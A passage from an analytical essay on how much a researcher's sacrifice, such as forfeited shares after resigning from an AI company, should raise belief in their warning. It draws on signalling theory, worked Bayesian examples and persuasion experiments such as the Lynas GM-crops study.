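Aschenbrenner's claim that investors were underestimating AI counts as "with interest" because he started a fund on that premise the same year, and anyone who believed him had a reason to invest with him. Losing his job at OpenAI does not change that classification.

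Sutskever's claims about Altman need to be judged separately. In May 2026 he testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's board that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). If people believed this, his OpenAI shares could lose value, but his own company could benefit from a competitor's troubles, so the claim is "mixed". It was probably also "mixed" in 2023, when he had no rival company to promote but might have gained influence from Altman's removal.

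Sutskever, who helped to organise Altman's removal, has also acknowledged that the process "seemed rushed". That admission reflects badly on him and helps Altman, so it is "against interest". By the reasoning in *Williamson*, it is good evidence that the board acted in haste, but no evidence that Altman lied.

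## Calculating how much a sacrifice should change a listener's mind

A listener may know what a researcher gave up, and which claims went against the researcher's interests, but still not know how much to change their mind. Someone who puts the chance of grave danger from AI at 10 percent could move to 11 percent, or to 90, after hearing a warning that involved a sacrifice. How far they should move depends on who else would have made the same sacrifice to give the same warning.

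### What words can convey on their own

Cheap talk from an interested party can still be informative. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. The two want somewhat different outcomes, and the sender faces no penalty for lying. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only a range that contains the fact. The reports can be more informative when the two parties' interests are closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in part of the proof and fixed them in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem itself was correct.

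Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be at any level from 0 to 100. The listener wants to be exactly as worried as the facts warrant, while the researcher wants the listener to be 10 points more worried. If the listener believed precise figures, the researcher would add 10 to each one. The listener would learn to subtract 10, the researcher would add more, and the figures would soon become uninformative.

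The researcher can still send a cruder message, saying "low" when the danger is below 30 and "high" when it is above. The listener responds with the midpoint of each range, a worry of 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the researcher would like a worry of 40, which is halfway between the two, so they never gain by lying. But if the researcher wanted 25 extra points of worry, they would say "high" whatever they knew, and the listener would learn nothing.

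When a researcher gives up shares in an AI company and does not take up work that depends on public alarm, their interests move closer to the listener's. Their later statements can therefore be more informative, separately from what the listener learns about them from the resignation.

### When a costly act separates people

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a costly act reveals information that words cannot. In his example, some job applicants produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2, but employers cannot see which are which. Education does not make applicants more productive, but each unit costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group ½. An employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

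Less productive applicants will not bother with education if 2 − y\* is less than 1. More productive applicants will acquire it if 2 − y\*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when

1 < y\* < 2

and education then sorts the two groups perfectly, even though it has taught them nothing useful.

A resigning researcher presents a difficulty, because an alarmed employee and an unalarmed one with the same contract forfeit the same shares. The difference has to come from elsewhere. Spence counts "psychic" costs as well as money, and staying has a psychic cost for someone who believes their work may contribute to a catastrophe. Let L be the value of what a researcher loses by resigning, and G what they gain if people believe the warning, such as attention or new work. Let R be the relief an alarmed researcher feels at no longer doing the work. An opportunist, meaning someone who would warn for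 gain whatever they believed, feels no such relief. The resignation separates the two when

L − R < G < L

The left side says that an alarmed researcher gains more than they lose, and the right side that an opportunist does not.

If G is worth $500,000 and R is worth $800,000, a resignation distinguishes alarmed researchers from opportunists when the loss is between $500,000 and $1.3 million. Opportunists would also resign if the loss were smaller, and even alarmed researchers would stay if it were larger. Colleagues with larger holdings may therefore still be worried even though they have not left.

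Within the range, a larger loss is no stronger evidence. A resignation that costs $1.2 million is no more convincing than one that costs $600,000, because the smaller loss already deters every opportunist from resigning. Likewise, in Spence's job market, any y\* between 1 and 2 sorts the applicants equally well, and a higher one only makes the productive group spend more on education.

Spence adds in a footnote that a signal can sort people by one ability but not by another. At best, resigning sorts researchers by sincerity, not by whether they are right about the danger. A researcher who is badly wrong about it feels the same relief at leaving as one who is right, so the inequality holds for both.

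### What the same exit would have cost someone else

Biologists faced this problem with animal displays. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a display such as the peacock's train is reliable because it is a burden. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modeled the idea mathematically. In the model, females cannot see a male's quality, only how much he advertises. Grafen proved that if better males advertise more and the arrangement is stable, the advertising must be honest, costly, and costlier for worse males. Advertising would not work if it were free or "equally costly to good and bad males".

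Many biologists took this as a vindication of Zahavi. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, say that these biologists, and Grafen himself, misread the model. Számadó and colleagues argue that signals are honest because cheating is costly, regardless of the cost to honest signallers. They cite models in which honest animals bear no net cost, and others in which honesty holds because better signallers gain more from the display. Fromhage (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, blames some of the confusion on Zahavi's use of "handicap" for several distinct ideas.

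Számadó and his colleagues' point implies that a resignation's strength as evidence depends on whether a colleague who did not share the researcher's alarm would also have left. A researcher may be so distressed by her work that leaving is a relief, even after accounting for the shares she loses. She has sacrificed nothing on balance, but her resignation is still good evidence of alarm if an unalarmed colleague would have stayed for the money. Another researcher may give up a fortune to start a company, but this is weak evidence of alarm if unalarmed colleagues regularly do the same.

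### Costs paid at once and costs that come later

In political science, Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a leader can convince another government that a threat is serious. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next, or they can tie their own hands by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for abandoning. Leaders in Fearon's model never bluff with either method, though he acknowledges that this logic doesn't hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, noted that mobilising troops does both at once, because it also improves the odds of winning a war, and showed that bluffing then becomes possible.

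Forfeited shares are a sunk cost. A researcher could tie their hands by publicly promising never to work for an AI company again, a promise that requires no immediate sacrifice but would be embarrassing to break. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied this kind of analysis to the intentions of governments and companies developing AI. It applies less neatly to warnings. A leader's determination makes them more likely to carry out a threat, but a researcher's determination is no guide to what AI will do.

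Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two types of cost to sunk costs and tied hands. These were costs paid in instalments, such as years of lower pay, and costs that the signaller can later recover. He tested all four types on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country threatening war over territory and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.27 when the country had sunk a high cost, compared with 3.42 when the threat was free. With a low sunk cost, the average was 2.99, which was not reliably different from the rating for the free threat. Small costs also failed to make the threat more believable when they took the form of tied hands or instalments.

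Recoverable costs were the exception, with ratings rising from 3.11 for a free threat to 4.04 at a low cost and 4.95 at a high one. But the country could get its money back only by carrying out the threat, which gave it a reason to keep its word. A researcher who resigns and then becomes famous or finds a better job makes up the loss without meeting any such condition, and an opportunist would too.

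These were imaginary countries, and the respondents had nothing at stake. In an earlier experiment with real payoffs, Quek found that players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so paying was evidence of resolve. But their opponents ignored it, giving way just as often whether or not a player had paid.

### A worked example

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A listener multiplies it by the odds they gave the claim beforehand:

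odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were.

Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, and a listener puts the chance that it is high at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The listener then hears from one insider. Of all insiders, 40 percent would sincerely warn if the danger is high, and 20 percent would sincerely but mistakenly warn if it is low. Another 20 percent are opportunists who would warn either way. These percentages are invented to show the method.

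If warning requires no sacrifice, the insider has a 60 percent chance of warning when the danger is high and a 40 percent chance when it is low. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A warning changes the odds of high danger to 1.5 to 9, a probability of about 14 percent.

Now suppose that warning requires a sacrifice that deters every opportunist and no one else. The chances fall to 40 percent and 20 percent, the ratio rises to 2, and the odds become 2 to 9, a probability of about 18 percent.

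Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 situations like this one, the danger is high in 100 and low in 900. Free warnings come in 60 of the high-danger cases and 360 of the low-danger ones, so 60 of the 420 warnings (14%) are correct. Costly warnings come in 40 of the high-danger cases and 180 of the low-danger ones, so 40 of the 220 (18%) are correct. Requiring a sacrifice removes 180 false warnings and only 20 true ones, but false warnings still outnumber true ones by more than four to one because high danger was unlikely to begin with.

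### The ceiling on what a sacrifice can prove

Learning about the sacrifice moved this listener by less than four percentage points, and a larger sacrifice would not have moved them further. If a and b are the chances of a sincere warning when the danger is high and low, and g is the chance of an opportunistic one, the ratio is

(a + g) / (b + g)

A sacrifice can only reduce g.

| Opportunists who still warn | Likelihood ratio | A 10 percent estimate becomes |
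|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.50 | 14.3% |
| 10% | 1.67 | 15.6% |
| 5% | 1.80 | 16.7% |
| None | 2.00 | 18.2% |

Once g reaches zero, the ratio is a/b, the weight of a sincere insider's opinion, and no sacrifice can raise it further. The listener ends up at the same 18 percent whether a researcher gives up $100 million or the smallest sum that deters every opportunist.

The sacrifice should therefore matter most to listeners who were most suspicious of the speaker's motives. A cynic who thinks 60 percent of insiders are opportunists would move only from 10 to 12 percent after a warning that cost the speaker nothing, but would move to 18 percent, like everyone else, after a costly one. A listener who never suspected the researcher of opportunism would already be at 18 percent from the warning alone, and should not move further on learning about the lost shares.

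A sacrifice can remove the suspicion of reporting bias, but it doesn't change the speaker's judgement, which limits how much the warning should change a listener's mind. The next table keeps the opportunists at 20 percent and changes only how often sincere insiders raise a false alarm.

| Sincere warnings if danger is high / low | After a free warning | After a costly warning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% / 5% | 21% | 47% |
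| 40% / 20% | 14% | 18% |
| 40% / 35% | 10.8% | 11.3% |
| 40% / 40% | 10% | 10% |

The sacrifice adds 26 points when insiders are excellent judges, half a point when they are poor judges, and nothing when their alarm has no connection with the danger. A warning from an excellent judge without a sacrifice is also worth more than a warning from a fair judge with one, 21 percent against 18. A listener with limited time would often do better to look into a departing researcher's track record than their share grants.

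How good a judge someone is depends on the claim. Coxon is unlikely to be honestly mistaken when he reports that colleagues admit their fears in private. Suppose 40 percent of insiders would sincerely report this if it were true and only 1 percent if it were false, and that the share of opportunists is still 20 percent. A listener who initially gave the claim a 10 percent chance of being true would raise that to 24 percent after a free report and 82 percent after a costly one. Losing his shares therefore lends far more support to his account of what colleagues say than to his forecast of what AI will do.

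The result also depends on the listener's starting estimate. With a ratio of 2, a listener who began at 1 percent ends at about 2 percent, and one who began at 50 percent ends at about 67 percent. Both have responded correctly to the same warning, but they still disagree about whether to be frightened.

### When the sacrifice stops working as a filter

A sacrifice cannot make a warning more believable to listeners who don't know about it. Until OpenAI's secret exit terms became public in May 2024, anyone who risked their vested equity by criticising the company would have sounded the same as someone risking nothing, and a listener using the numbers above would have stopped at 14 percent. An opportunist can also exaggerate a loss that nobody can check, and a listener who suspects this should give the sacrifice less than full weight.

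A sacrifice is also weaker evidence when some insiders are wealthy. If half the opportunists in the example are rich enough not to mind the loss, 10 percent of insiders still warn for gain, and the listener's estimate should rise only to 15.6 percent. The same loss may keep sincere researchers with little money from speaking. Listeners would then hear mostly from people who could afford the loss, and the amount given up would look like a bigger sacrifice than it was.

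A later reward can weaken the evidence from a resignation only if the researcher expected it. In the inequality L − R < G < L, an expected book contract, investment fund or senior post elsewhere raises G. Once G exceeds L, opportunists resign along with everyone else, and the listener's ratio returns to 1.5 however large the forfeited sum. A researcher's expectations are harder to establish than what they later received, but one useful sign is whether people who left earlier had already been well rewarded. For example, once investors had backed Sutskever's new company, an ambitious researcher had more reason to think that leaving over safety could pay.

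### What the example assumes

The example assumes that a sacrifice deters opportunists but not sincere insiders. In practice it will also deter sincere insiders who are only moderately worried. This helps the listener if the most worried insiders are also the best informed. Suppose only 20 percent of insiders would make the sacrifice when the danger is high and 5 percent when it is low. The ratio is then 4, and the listener ends at 31 percent. The ceiling still applies, but it rises to the value of a very confident insider's opinion. The ratio would fall if the sacrifice instead selected people whose belief no evidence could change.

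The calculation also assumes that opportunists warn equally often whether the danger is high or low. If warnings attract more attention or money when the danger is high, opportunists will warn more often then, and even their warnings will be some evidence of danger.

The example assumes a single insider, chosen before anyone knew what they would do, but reporters seek out the people who warn. A company with thousands of employees will probably contain at least one who would resign in alarm even if the danger were low, so learning that somebody resigned is much weaker evidence than a ratio of 2 suggests. Silence is also evidence. If a listener moves from 10 to 14 percent when an insider warns without sacrificing anything, they must move down to about 7 percent when an insider who could have given that warning does not.

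Listeners can also count the same evidence twice. The calculation treats the insider's opinion as new information, but a researcher may have become alarmed by reading published papers and arguments that the listener has already considered. In that case, the resignation shows that one more person found that material convincing. The warning should count for more if it rests on something the listener had no access to, such as unreleased test results.

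The largest assumption is that the listener knows the percentages. Spence's employers could learn theirs, because they hired people, watched them work and corrected their beliefs before hiring again. Nobody has been able to do this for warnings of extinction. Listeners have to guess how often insiders would raise a false alarm, and in the second table, changing that guess alone moves the listener's estimate after a costly warning from 10 percent to 47 percent.

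## What experiments show about speakers who argue against their own interest

In theory, a listener should give somewhat more weight to a warning that goes against the speaker's own interest. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether people do. They usually give every participant the same argument and vary what each one knows about the speaker, so any difference in persuasion must come from how people see the speaker.

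### A criminal who wants stronger courts

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams published one of the earliest of these experiments in 1966. A criminal and a prosecutor argued for stronger or weaker courts, so each could speak for or against his own interest. Wood lists this experiment among several in which speakers who took an unexpected position generally seemed more honest, sincere, expert and impartial, and were more persuasive, than those who took the expected one.

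The criminal's call for stronger courts ran against his interest, but he gave up nothing to make it. The experiment is therefore closer to Coxon's suggestion of a ban on improving models, which could hurt his own prospects, than to his loss of shares when he resigned.

In the mayoral-candidate experiment that Wood ran with Eagly and Chaiken in 1978, some participants also learned that the candidate was speaking to the company's workers. He was risking their votes, because their employer might get into financial trouble if it followed his advice. These participants found him more persuasive than participants who thought he was speaking to environmentalists and people in the tourist trade.

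The candidate was also more persuasive with a background in industry than with one in environmental work. If this result carries over to AI researchers, people should find the same warning more persuasive from Coxon than from Hubinger, even if neither man had given up any shares. Coxon spent most of his career training models, so an audience might expect him to think well of the technology, whereas Hubinger's job is to study how it could go wrong.

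These experiments compare a speaker who defies expectations with one who confirms them. Someone reading about a resignation may instead compare the former employee with a person who has no stake in the matter, such as a university researcher. Wood reports that a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano included a speaker about whom participants had no expectations. A speaker who took the position people expected of him seemed slightly less credible than this neutral speaker but was just as persuasive. An obvious motive may therefore damage a speaker less than sceptics assume, so a sacrifice would have less damage to repair.

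Wood also notes that taking an unexpected position did not always give speakers the predicted advantage. She suspected that some researchers had failed to create the expectations they meant to violate, since few checked what participants expected. The same can happen outside the laboratory. A reader who doesn't know that AI companies pay their staff partly in shares has no reason to expect an employee to stay quiet, and so no reason to be impressed when one speaks.

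### Personal interest and group loyalty

Researchers who resign and criticise their company usually act against both their own financial interest and the interest of their former colleagues. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) separated these two kinds of interest in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*.

In their first experiment, 66 students at Ohio State University read the opening of a letter about who should receive free tuition at another university. The writer was Bill Johnston, a Black student whose parents had not attended his university. Some participants learned that only one student could win, and in their letter Johnston recommended either himself or a rival finalist. Others learned that the money would go to a whole group, and Johnston recommended either minority students or the children of alumni. The participants were all White and none had parents who had attended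 Ohio State, so they belonged to neither group.

They rated how trustworthy Johnston seemed and how much his choice surprised them, on scales from −3 to 3.

| Johnston recommended | Trustworthiness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Himself | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| A rival finalist | 1.86 | 2.13 |
| His own group | 1.36 | −1.26 |
| Another group | 0.87 | 1.56 |

Johnston gained about a point of trust by recommending a rival. Recommending another group also surprised participants, but it gained him no trust. His rating was lower than when he backed his own group, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

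The "unexpected" group in this experiment was always the children of alumni, and participants might have been surprised to see anyone support them. To address this weakness, the researchers ran a further test with 48 people, some of whom read a letter from a White student whose parents were alumni. Again, students who backed the other group surprised participants more but were not more trusted, with ratings of 1.42 and 1.38.

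Petty and colleagues explain the result by noting that going against one's own group can look disloyal as well as selfless. When participants wrote down why they thought Johnston had made his choice, 39 percent of those who saw him recommend a rival mentioned selflessness. Nobody who read about groups mentioned selfishness or selflessness. Yet Johnston presumably lost his own chance of free tuition when he argued that the money should go to another group, and the participants seem to have given him no credit for that.

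A departing AI researcher could have the same trouble. Coxon forfeited his own shares, which resembles recommending a rival for the scholarship, but he also accused people he had worked with of acting irresponsibly, which resembles siding against one's group. The experiment suggests that a headline that emphasised the forfeited shares would do more for his credibility than one that emphasised his criticism of colleagues, though Petty and colleagues did not test a speaker who gave up something of his own and criticised his group in the same message.

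Criticising one's own side seems to help more in research on politicians. *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change* (Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, 2019) cites Berinsky's experiments on rumours about health-care reform, and two earlier works, for the finding that politicians gain credibility when their message seems to damage their own party. This tends to hold whatever the listener's politics. The two sets of results may differ because a politician who angers the party visibly risks a career, while a student who recommends another group for a scholarship may not seem to risk much. If so, employees who criticise their company should gain more trust when the audience can see what they stand to lose personally.

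Even a small gesture, such as praising an opponent, can help a politician. Combs and Keller (2010), in *Politicians and Trustworthiness*, ran three studies comparing reactions to a politician who praised an opponent with reactions to one who, more typically, attacked the opponent or praised himself. Participants placed more trust in the politician who praised his opponent and were more willing to consider voting for him. The result did not depend on party affiliation.

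But if praising an opponent wins votes, a politician who knows this has a reason to do it, and the praise is no longer against the politician's interest. A resignation is likewise weaker evidence if the researcher expects to be admired for it.

### Trusting a speaker or checking the argument

Speaking against one's interest could change minds in two ways. Listeners may decide that the speaker is honest and accept the message without examining it closely, which helps any argument. Or they may be surprised, wonder why the speaker would say such a thing, and examine the message more closely, which helps strong arguments and hurts weak ones.

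Psychologists can test whether people are reading carefully by giving some of them strong arguments for a proposal and others weak arguments for the same proposal. The strong arguments should persuade careful readers much more than the weak ones. If both versions persuade about equally well, people probably aren't paying much attention to the arguments.

According to Petty and colleagues, a 1995 study by Priester and Petty found that people trusted the source of a written message more when he argued against his own interest, but the quality of his arguments then made less difference to them. This happened mainly among people with a low "need for cognition", a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys thinking. People who scored high examined the arguments regardless of who was making them.

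Listeners who check an argument less carefully because the speaker made a sacrifice are making a mistake, since a sacrifice is evidence that the speaker is sincere, not that the reasoning is sound. When a researcher gives up a fortune to warn about AI, the listeners least inclined to check the argument may therefore accept it more readily than it deserves.

The second experiment by Petty and colleagues shows the opposite response. They gave 288 students an article by a student at another university, arguing that certain students should get free tuition in return for working for the university. The writer proposed this either for his own group or for another group. Earlier tests had shown that proposing it for another group was surprising but not a reason for extra trust. The strong version argued, for example, that the money saved would help the university recruit outstanding professors,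 while the weak version said it would pay for paint, mowing equipment and shrubs.

The students then rated the scheme from 1 to 9.

| Writer argued for | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own group | 5.04 | 4.83 | 0.21 |
| Another group | 5.94 | 4.65 | 1.29 |

Students hardly distinguished between a strong article that cited Nobel-quality professors and a weak one that cited new paint when the writer supported his own group, but they did when he supported another group. The surprise of his supporting another group raised the strong article's rating by 0.90 and lowered the weak one's by 0.18.

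The pattern was sharper among students who did not enjoy thinking. For them, an unexpected writer added 1.07 points to the strong article and subtracted 0.90 from the weak one. These figures are rough because each average comes from only 32 to 42 students. Students who enjoyed thinking preferred the strong article whether or not the writer surprised them.

A Black student was more persuasive overall when he supported the children of alumni than when he supported minorities, while a White student with alumni parents was about equally persuasive either way. This result does not fit the account neatly, and Petty and colleagues had not predicted it. They suggest that White participants may have paid more attention to the position the Black student took. The extra scrutiny of arguments, however, appeared with both writers.

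Petty and colleagues infer from these results that when a speaker is both surprising and evidently unselfish, trust outweighs surprise and people check the message less. When the speaker is merely surprising, people check it more. The researchers had not yet compared the two kinds of speaker in a single persuasion experiment, and they did not measure surprise and persuasion in the same participants, so their explanation fits the results but remains partly untested.

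If it is right, how a journalist reports a resignation could affect how readers treat the argument. Readers may accept the warning on trust if they first learn that the researcher gave up millions, but look for the reasons if they first learn that someone who built these systems now wants to halt them. Readers who look for reasons will be harder to persuade with a short post that asserts a danger without explaining it, and easier to persuade with a detailed case.

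### Three versions of Mark Lynas's speech

Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified (GM) crops, explained in a 2013 speech to the Oxford Farming Conference why he had come to support them. Lyons and colleagues used the speech to test a conversion message, in which a speaker explains why they gave up an earlier, opposite position.

In the spring of 2017, researchers showed each of 727 American adults one of three video clips from a speech by Mark Lynas. Each clip began with a title card that introduced him as the author of two books on climate change.

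- In the plain clip, which lasted 90 seconds, he argued that GM crops need less insecticide, bring large benefits to farmers in developing countries, are popular enough for farmers to have pirated them, and are safer and more precise than conventional breeding.
- In the brief conversion clip, which lasted 83 seconds, he listed what he used to believe about GM crops, called those beliefs myths, and made the same four points.
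- The full conversion clip added an explanation and lasted 3 minutes 15 seconds. He had realised that the movement he helped to lead was hostile to science, while he was relying on science in his campaigning on climate change. He then read the research on GM crops and changed his mind.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinions on GM food, including whether they would be comfortable eating it and whether they would support a ban on growing it. They then rated Lynas's credibility and the strength of each of his arguments on seven-point scales. The credibility questions covered his sincerity, honesty, trustworthiness, reliability, accuracy and expertise.

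The researchers wanted to know whether conversion changed opinions by making Lynas seem more credible or his arguments seem stronger. They estimated how much each conversion clip raised each rating compared with the plain clip, then multiplied that by how much opinions improved with each extra rating point. The analysis included 597 participants.

| | Speaker's credibility | Strength of arguments |
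|---|---|---|
| Rise after the brief conversion clip | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Rise after the full conversion clip | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Improvement in opinion per extra point | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Improvement by this route, full clip | 0.006 | 0.15 |

The conversion clips made the arguments seem stronger, and people who found the arguments stronger viewed GM food more favourably. Neither clip reliably raised Lynas's credibility. The brief clip raised the argument ratings as much as the full one, so the explanation seems to have added little.

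Lyons and colleagues also asked whether participants thought Lynas had gathered new information, thought carefully, or been manipulated by others. Reich and Tormala had proposed in 2013 that people find a speaker who contradicts himself more persuasive if they attribute the change to new information or further thought. Such attributions did not explain the effect of the conversion clips either.

Hearing about the conversion shifted opinions slightly more than hearing the plain argument. The paper's estimates add up to an extra gain of about 0.08 for the brief clip and 0.13 for the full one. These totals include a slight effect in the other direction that neither rating explains. Opinions on the same scale had a standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ, of 0.75, so the average gain was about a tenth of a standard deviation for the brief clip and a sixth for the full one.

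The manuscript appears to contain a misprint that bears on the main conclusion. It gives a likely range of 0.0023 to 0.0234 for the full clip's effect through credibility. That range excludes zero, which would mean the effect was real, but the text reports no such effect. The first figure is probably missing a minus sign. Even if the printed range is correct, credibility accounts for far less of the change than the arguments do.

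### Why the result may overstate the case against credibility

Lyons and colleagues subtitled their paper "Strong Arguments, Not Costly Signals". The experiment supports the first half of that subtitle better than the second.

When asked whether the speaker had changed his mind about GM crops, 54 percent of people who saw the plain clip said yes, although nothing in the clip indicated this, compared with 92 and 91 percent for the two conversion clips. Perhaps some recognised Lynas, or guessed that an environmentalist who supports GM crops must once have opposed them. If people see converts as more honest, about half of the comparison group may already have seen Lynas that way, which would make any gain in credibility harder to detect.

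The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. For the full clip, the 0.13-point rise in credibility has a margin of error of about 0.22, so the true change could be anywhere from a small fall to a rise of about a third of a point. But at 0.05 per point, Lynas would have needed to gain about three points of credibility on a seven-point scale to match the effect of the arguments.

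That comparison assumes the two ratings are independent, but they may not be. People who trust a speaker may also rate his arguments as stronger, so the argument ratings could include part of the effect of trust. Participants also gave their opinions on GM food before they rated the arguments, so some may have given high ratings to justify the opinions they had just expressed.

It is also unclear whether the conversion itself made the arguments seem stronger. The conversion clips stated and rejected common objections to GM crops, which the plain clip did not. Earlier research had found that messages that raise and answer objections are more persuasive than one-sided ones. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2019) article about the study, Lyons gives this as the reason the conversion message worked better. A speaker who had always supported GM crops might have done just as well by answering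 the same objections, but the experiment did not test this.

Lyons and colleagues argue that conversion made people examine the arguments more carefully, and that the resulting opinions should therefore last. But all three clips made the same four points, and no group heard a weak version of them. Comparing reactions to strong and weak arguments, as Petty and colleagues did, would have shown whether people were examining the arguments more carefully. Without that comparison, the higher ratings could mean that people thought harder or just that they liked a message with objections and answers.

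### What Lynas's change of mind implies for resignations

Lynas did not give up a large sum of money when he changed his mind. Lyons and colleagues suggest that a convert may have to admit a mistake, face stigma and lose support from former allies. These consequences can be serious, but the clips focused on what Lynas believed and why, so participants had little reason to think about what he had lost. Admitting a change of mind did not noticeably increase trust in this one speaker, but the experiment did not test how people would respond if they learned that he had lost millions of dollars.

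Many departing AI researchers are not converts in the same sense. Someone may have feared AI for years, joined a company hoping to make the technology safer, and then decided the job did more harm than good. That person changed course but never believed that AI was safe. Kokotajlo's account is closer to a conversion, though on a narrower question, because he said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly.

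Lynas also went from opposing a technology to supporting it, and his new view matched the conclusion of the US National Academies of Science that GM crops are as safe to eat as others. Departing AI researchers usually go from building a technology to warning against it, and experts still dispute the risks. Lyons and colleagues acknowledge that people may respond differently to someone who turns from support to opposition, or away from a scientific consensus.

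An older experiment more closely resembles a resignation. Dutton published it in 1973 as *The Maverick Effect: Increased Communicator Credibility as a Result of Abandoning a Career*. According to Lyons and colleagues, his speakers had left a comfortable position for a new one, apparently on principle. People trusted them more than speakers who repeated their organisation's official line, and changed their opinions more in response to them.

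Dutton's result and Lynas's may both be right. Abandoning a career is a visible loss, so people can infer something about the speaker's motives from it, while a change of opinion could be sincere, confused or convenient. But Dutton compared his mavericks with speakers who followed the official line, so his result shows only that a former employee may be more credible than a company spokesperson. It doesn't show whether a former employee is more credible than an independent expert who never had anything to lose.

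Levine and Valle found in 1975 that people thought better of a speaker against alcohol who was a reformed alcoholic than of one who had never drunk. The reformed alcoholic had given something up but also knew about drinking from experience, and either could explain the result. Similarly, if the public trusts a former Anthropic employee more than an outside critic, it may be because the employee lost shares or because the employee has seen how the company works.

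The Lynas experiment suggests that someone planning a public resignation could use the message to answer objections. Rather than tell readers what he lost, Coxon could set out the reasons people give for staying at an AI company, such as the hope of making it safer from inside, and explain why they no longer persuade him. Researchers who have given up nothing could do the same, and would get whatever advantage comes from answering objections.

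### How well these experiments fit warnings about AI

Participants in these experiments could judge most of the arguments themselves. Any student can see that better professors are a stronger reason for a policy than fresh paint. Far fewer people can tell good arguments from bad ones about whether a superintelligent system would pursue the wrong goals. A surprised listener who decides to look closely at such a warning may still be unable to evaluate it, and may instead judge it by how honest the speaker seems or whether the conclusion sounds absurd.

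The experiments also used topics on which people could easily change their minds. Participants in the mayoral experiment began with no preference, and the students in Ohio had no stake in a tuition scheme at another university. In the Lynas study, only 19 percent thought that genetic modification was a very or extremely important issue, and 8 percent said they knew a lot about it. Lyons told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the study made him more optimistic about changing minds on issues not yet "totally polluted by ideology". AI may still be such an issue for some people. Others already connect it with politics, their jobs or their view of technology companies, and the experiments are much weaker evidence of how they would respond.

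Believing a warning of extinction also requires a larger change of view than believing a speech about river pollution. Someone can accept that a factory should spend more on waste disposal without changing many of their other beliefs. Accepting that AI may soon kill everyone could affect whether they save for retirement or have children, so they have more reason to resist the conclusion even if they trust the speaker.

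The Lynas study measured opinions right after the clip, before anyone had answered Lynas. When a researcher resigns, the company may respond within hours, other experts may disagree, and most people will have moved on to other news within a week. Lyons and colleagues expected the change in opinion to last but left that for later research to test.

None of these experiments varied how much money a speaker had lost. In Quek's study of imaginary countries, only large sunk costs made a threat more believable, so people might respond differently to Kokotajlo if they heard he had risked $17,000 instead of $1.7 million. But a country threatening war is trying to prove its resolve, not its honesty. People judging Kokotajlo's honesty might care only that he was willing to lose money at all, or that the loss was most of what his family owned.

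## Comparing what warners say with what they do

Most of the speakers in those experiments only talked, and their audiences could not see whether they acted on what they said. But when an AI researcher warns that AI could kill everyone, listeners can often find out where the researcher works, what they work on and whether they own shares in the company.

### Conduct as evidence of belief

In 2009 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that people protect themselves from deception by watching what others do. They take a belief more seriously when the person professing it acts in ways that would be strange for someone who did not hold it. Henrich called such actions credibility-enhancing displays. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues (2018), in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods*, give the standard example of someone who says that a wild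 mushroom is safe to eat. Eating the mushroom is much better evidence that the speaker believes this than saying so, because a person with doubts would risk being poisoned.

A display, in Henrich's sense, doesn't have to be a sacrifice. Someone who believes a mushroom is safe expects to lose nothing by eating it. With a costly signal, as usually understood, the speaker visibly gives something up. The two ideas are more similar if, as Számadó and colleagues argue, signals stay honest because of what a cheat would lose by sending them. Henrich's theory gives listeners reason to look at ordinary choices as well as large sacrifices. A researcher who turns down an interesting project because it would make models more capable may lose no money, but a colleague without her fears would have had no reason to refuse.

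### Organisers who bought their own solar panels

The best field test comes from a campaign in Connecticut that offered households solar panels at a group price. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador" who encouraged residents to sign up, and about a third of the ambassadors bought panels through the campaign. Kraft-Todd and colleagues found that, across 58 towns, ambassadors who bought panels this way recruited 62.8 percent more residents than those who didn't. A near-final draft of the paper gives 38 percent across 56 towns, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

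Ambassadors who bought panels may have been keener, or may have lived in towns with better installers. To allow for this, Kraft-Todd and colleagues estimated the effect from differences in the ambassadors' roofs. Only people with suitable roofs could take part, and the amount of shade on a roof should be unrelated to how persuasive its owner is. They still found about 27 extra installations per town.

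They then ran two experiments online. In the first, 200 people read an appeal from an ambassador and rated how likely they would be to install solar panels, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the ambassador had installed panels himself and 3.97 if he had not. In the second, 399 people also read that they had overheard the ambassador say in confidence what he thought of solar power. The average was 4.89 for an ambassador who had no panels but privately believed in them, and only 2.46 for one who had panels but privately doubted them. Installing panels therefore seems to persuade people mainly by showing what the ambassador believes, and it matters much less when people have better evidence of his beliefs.

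If people treat AI researchers the same way, an executive's leaked message admitting fear could be as persuasive as a resignation. Coxon's report that colleagues admit their fears in private is weaker evidence than a leaked message would be, because the public hears it second-hand.

### Climate researchers with large homes

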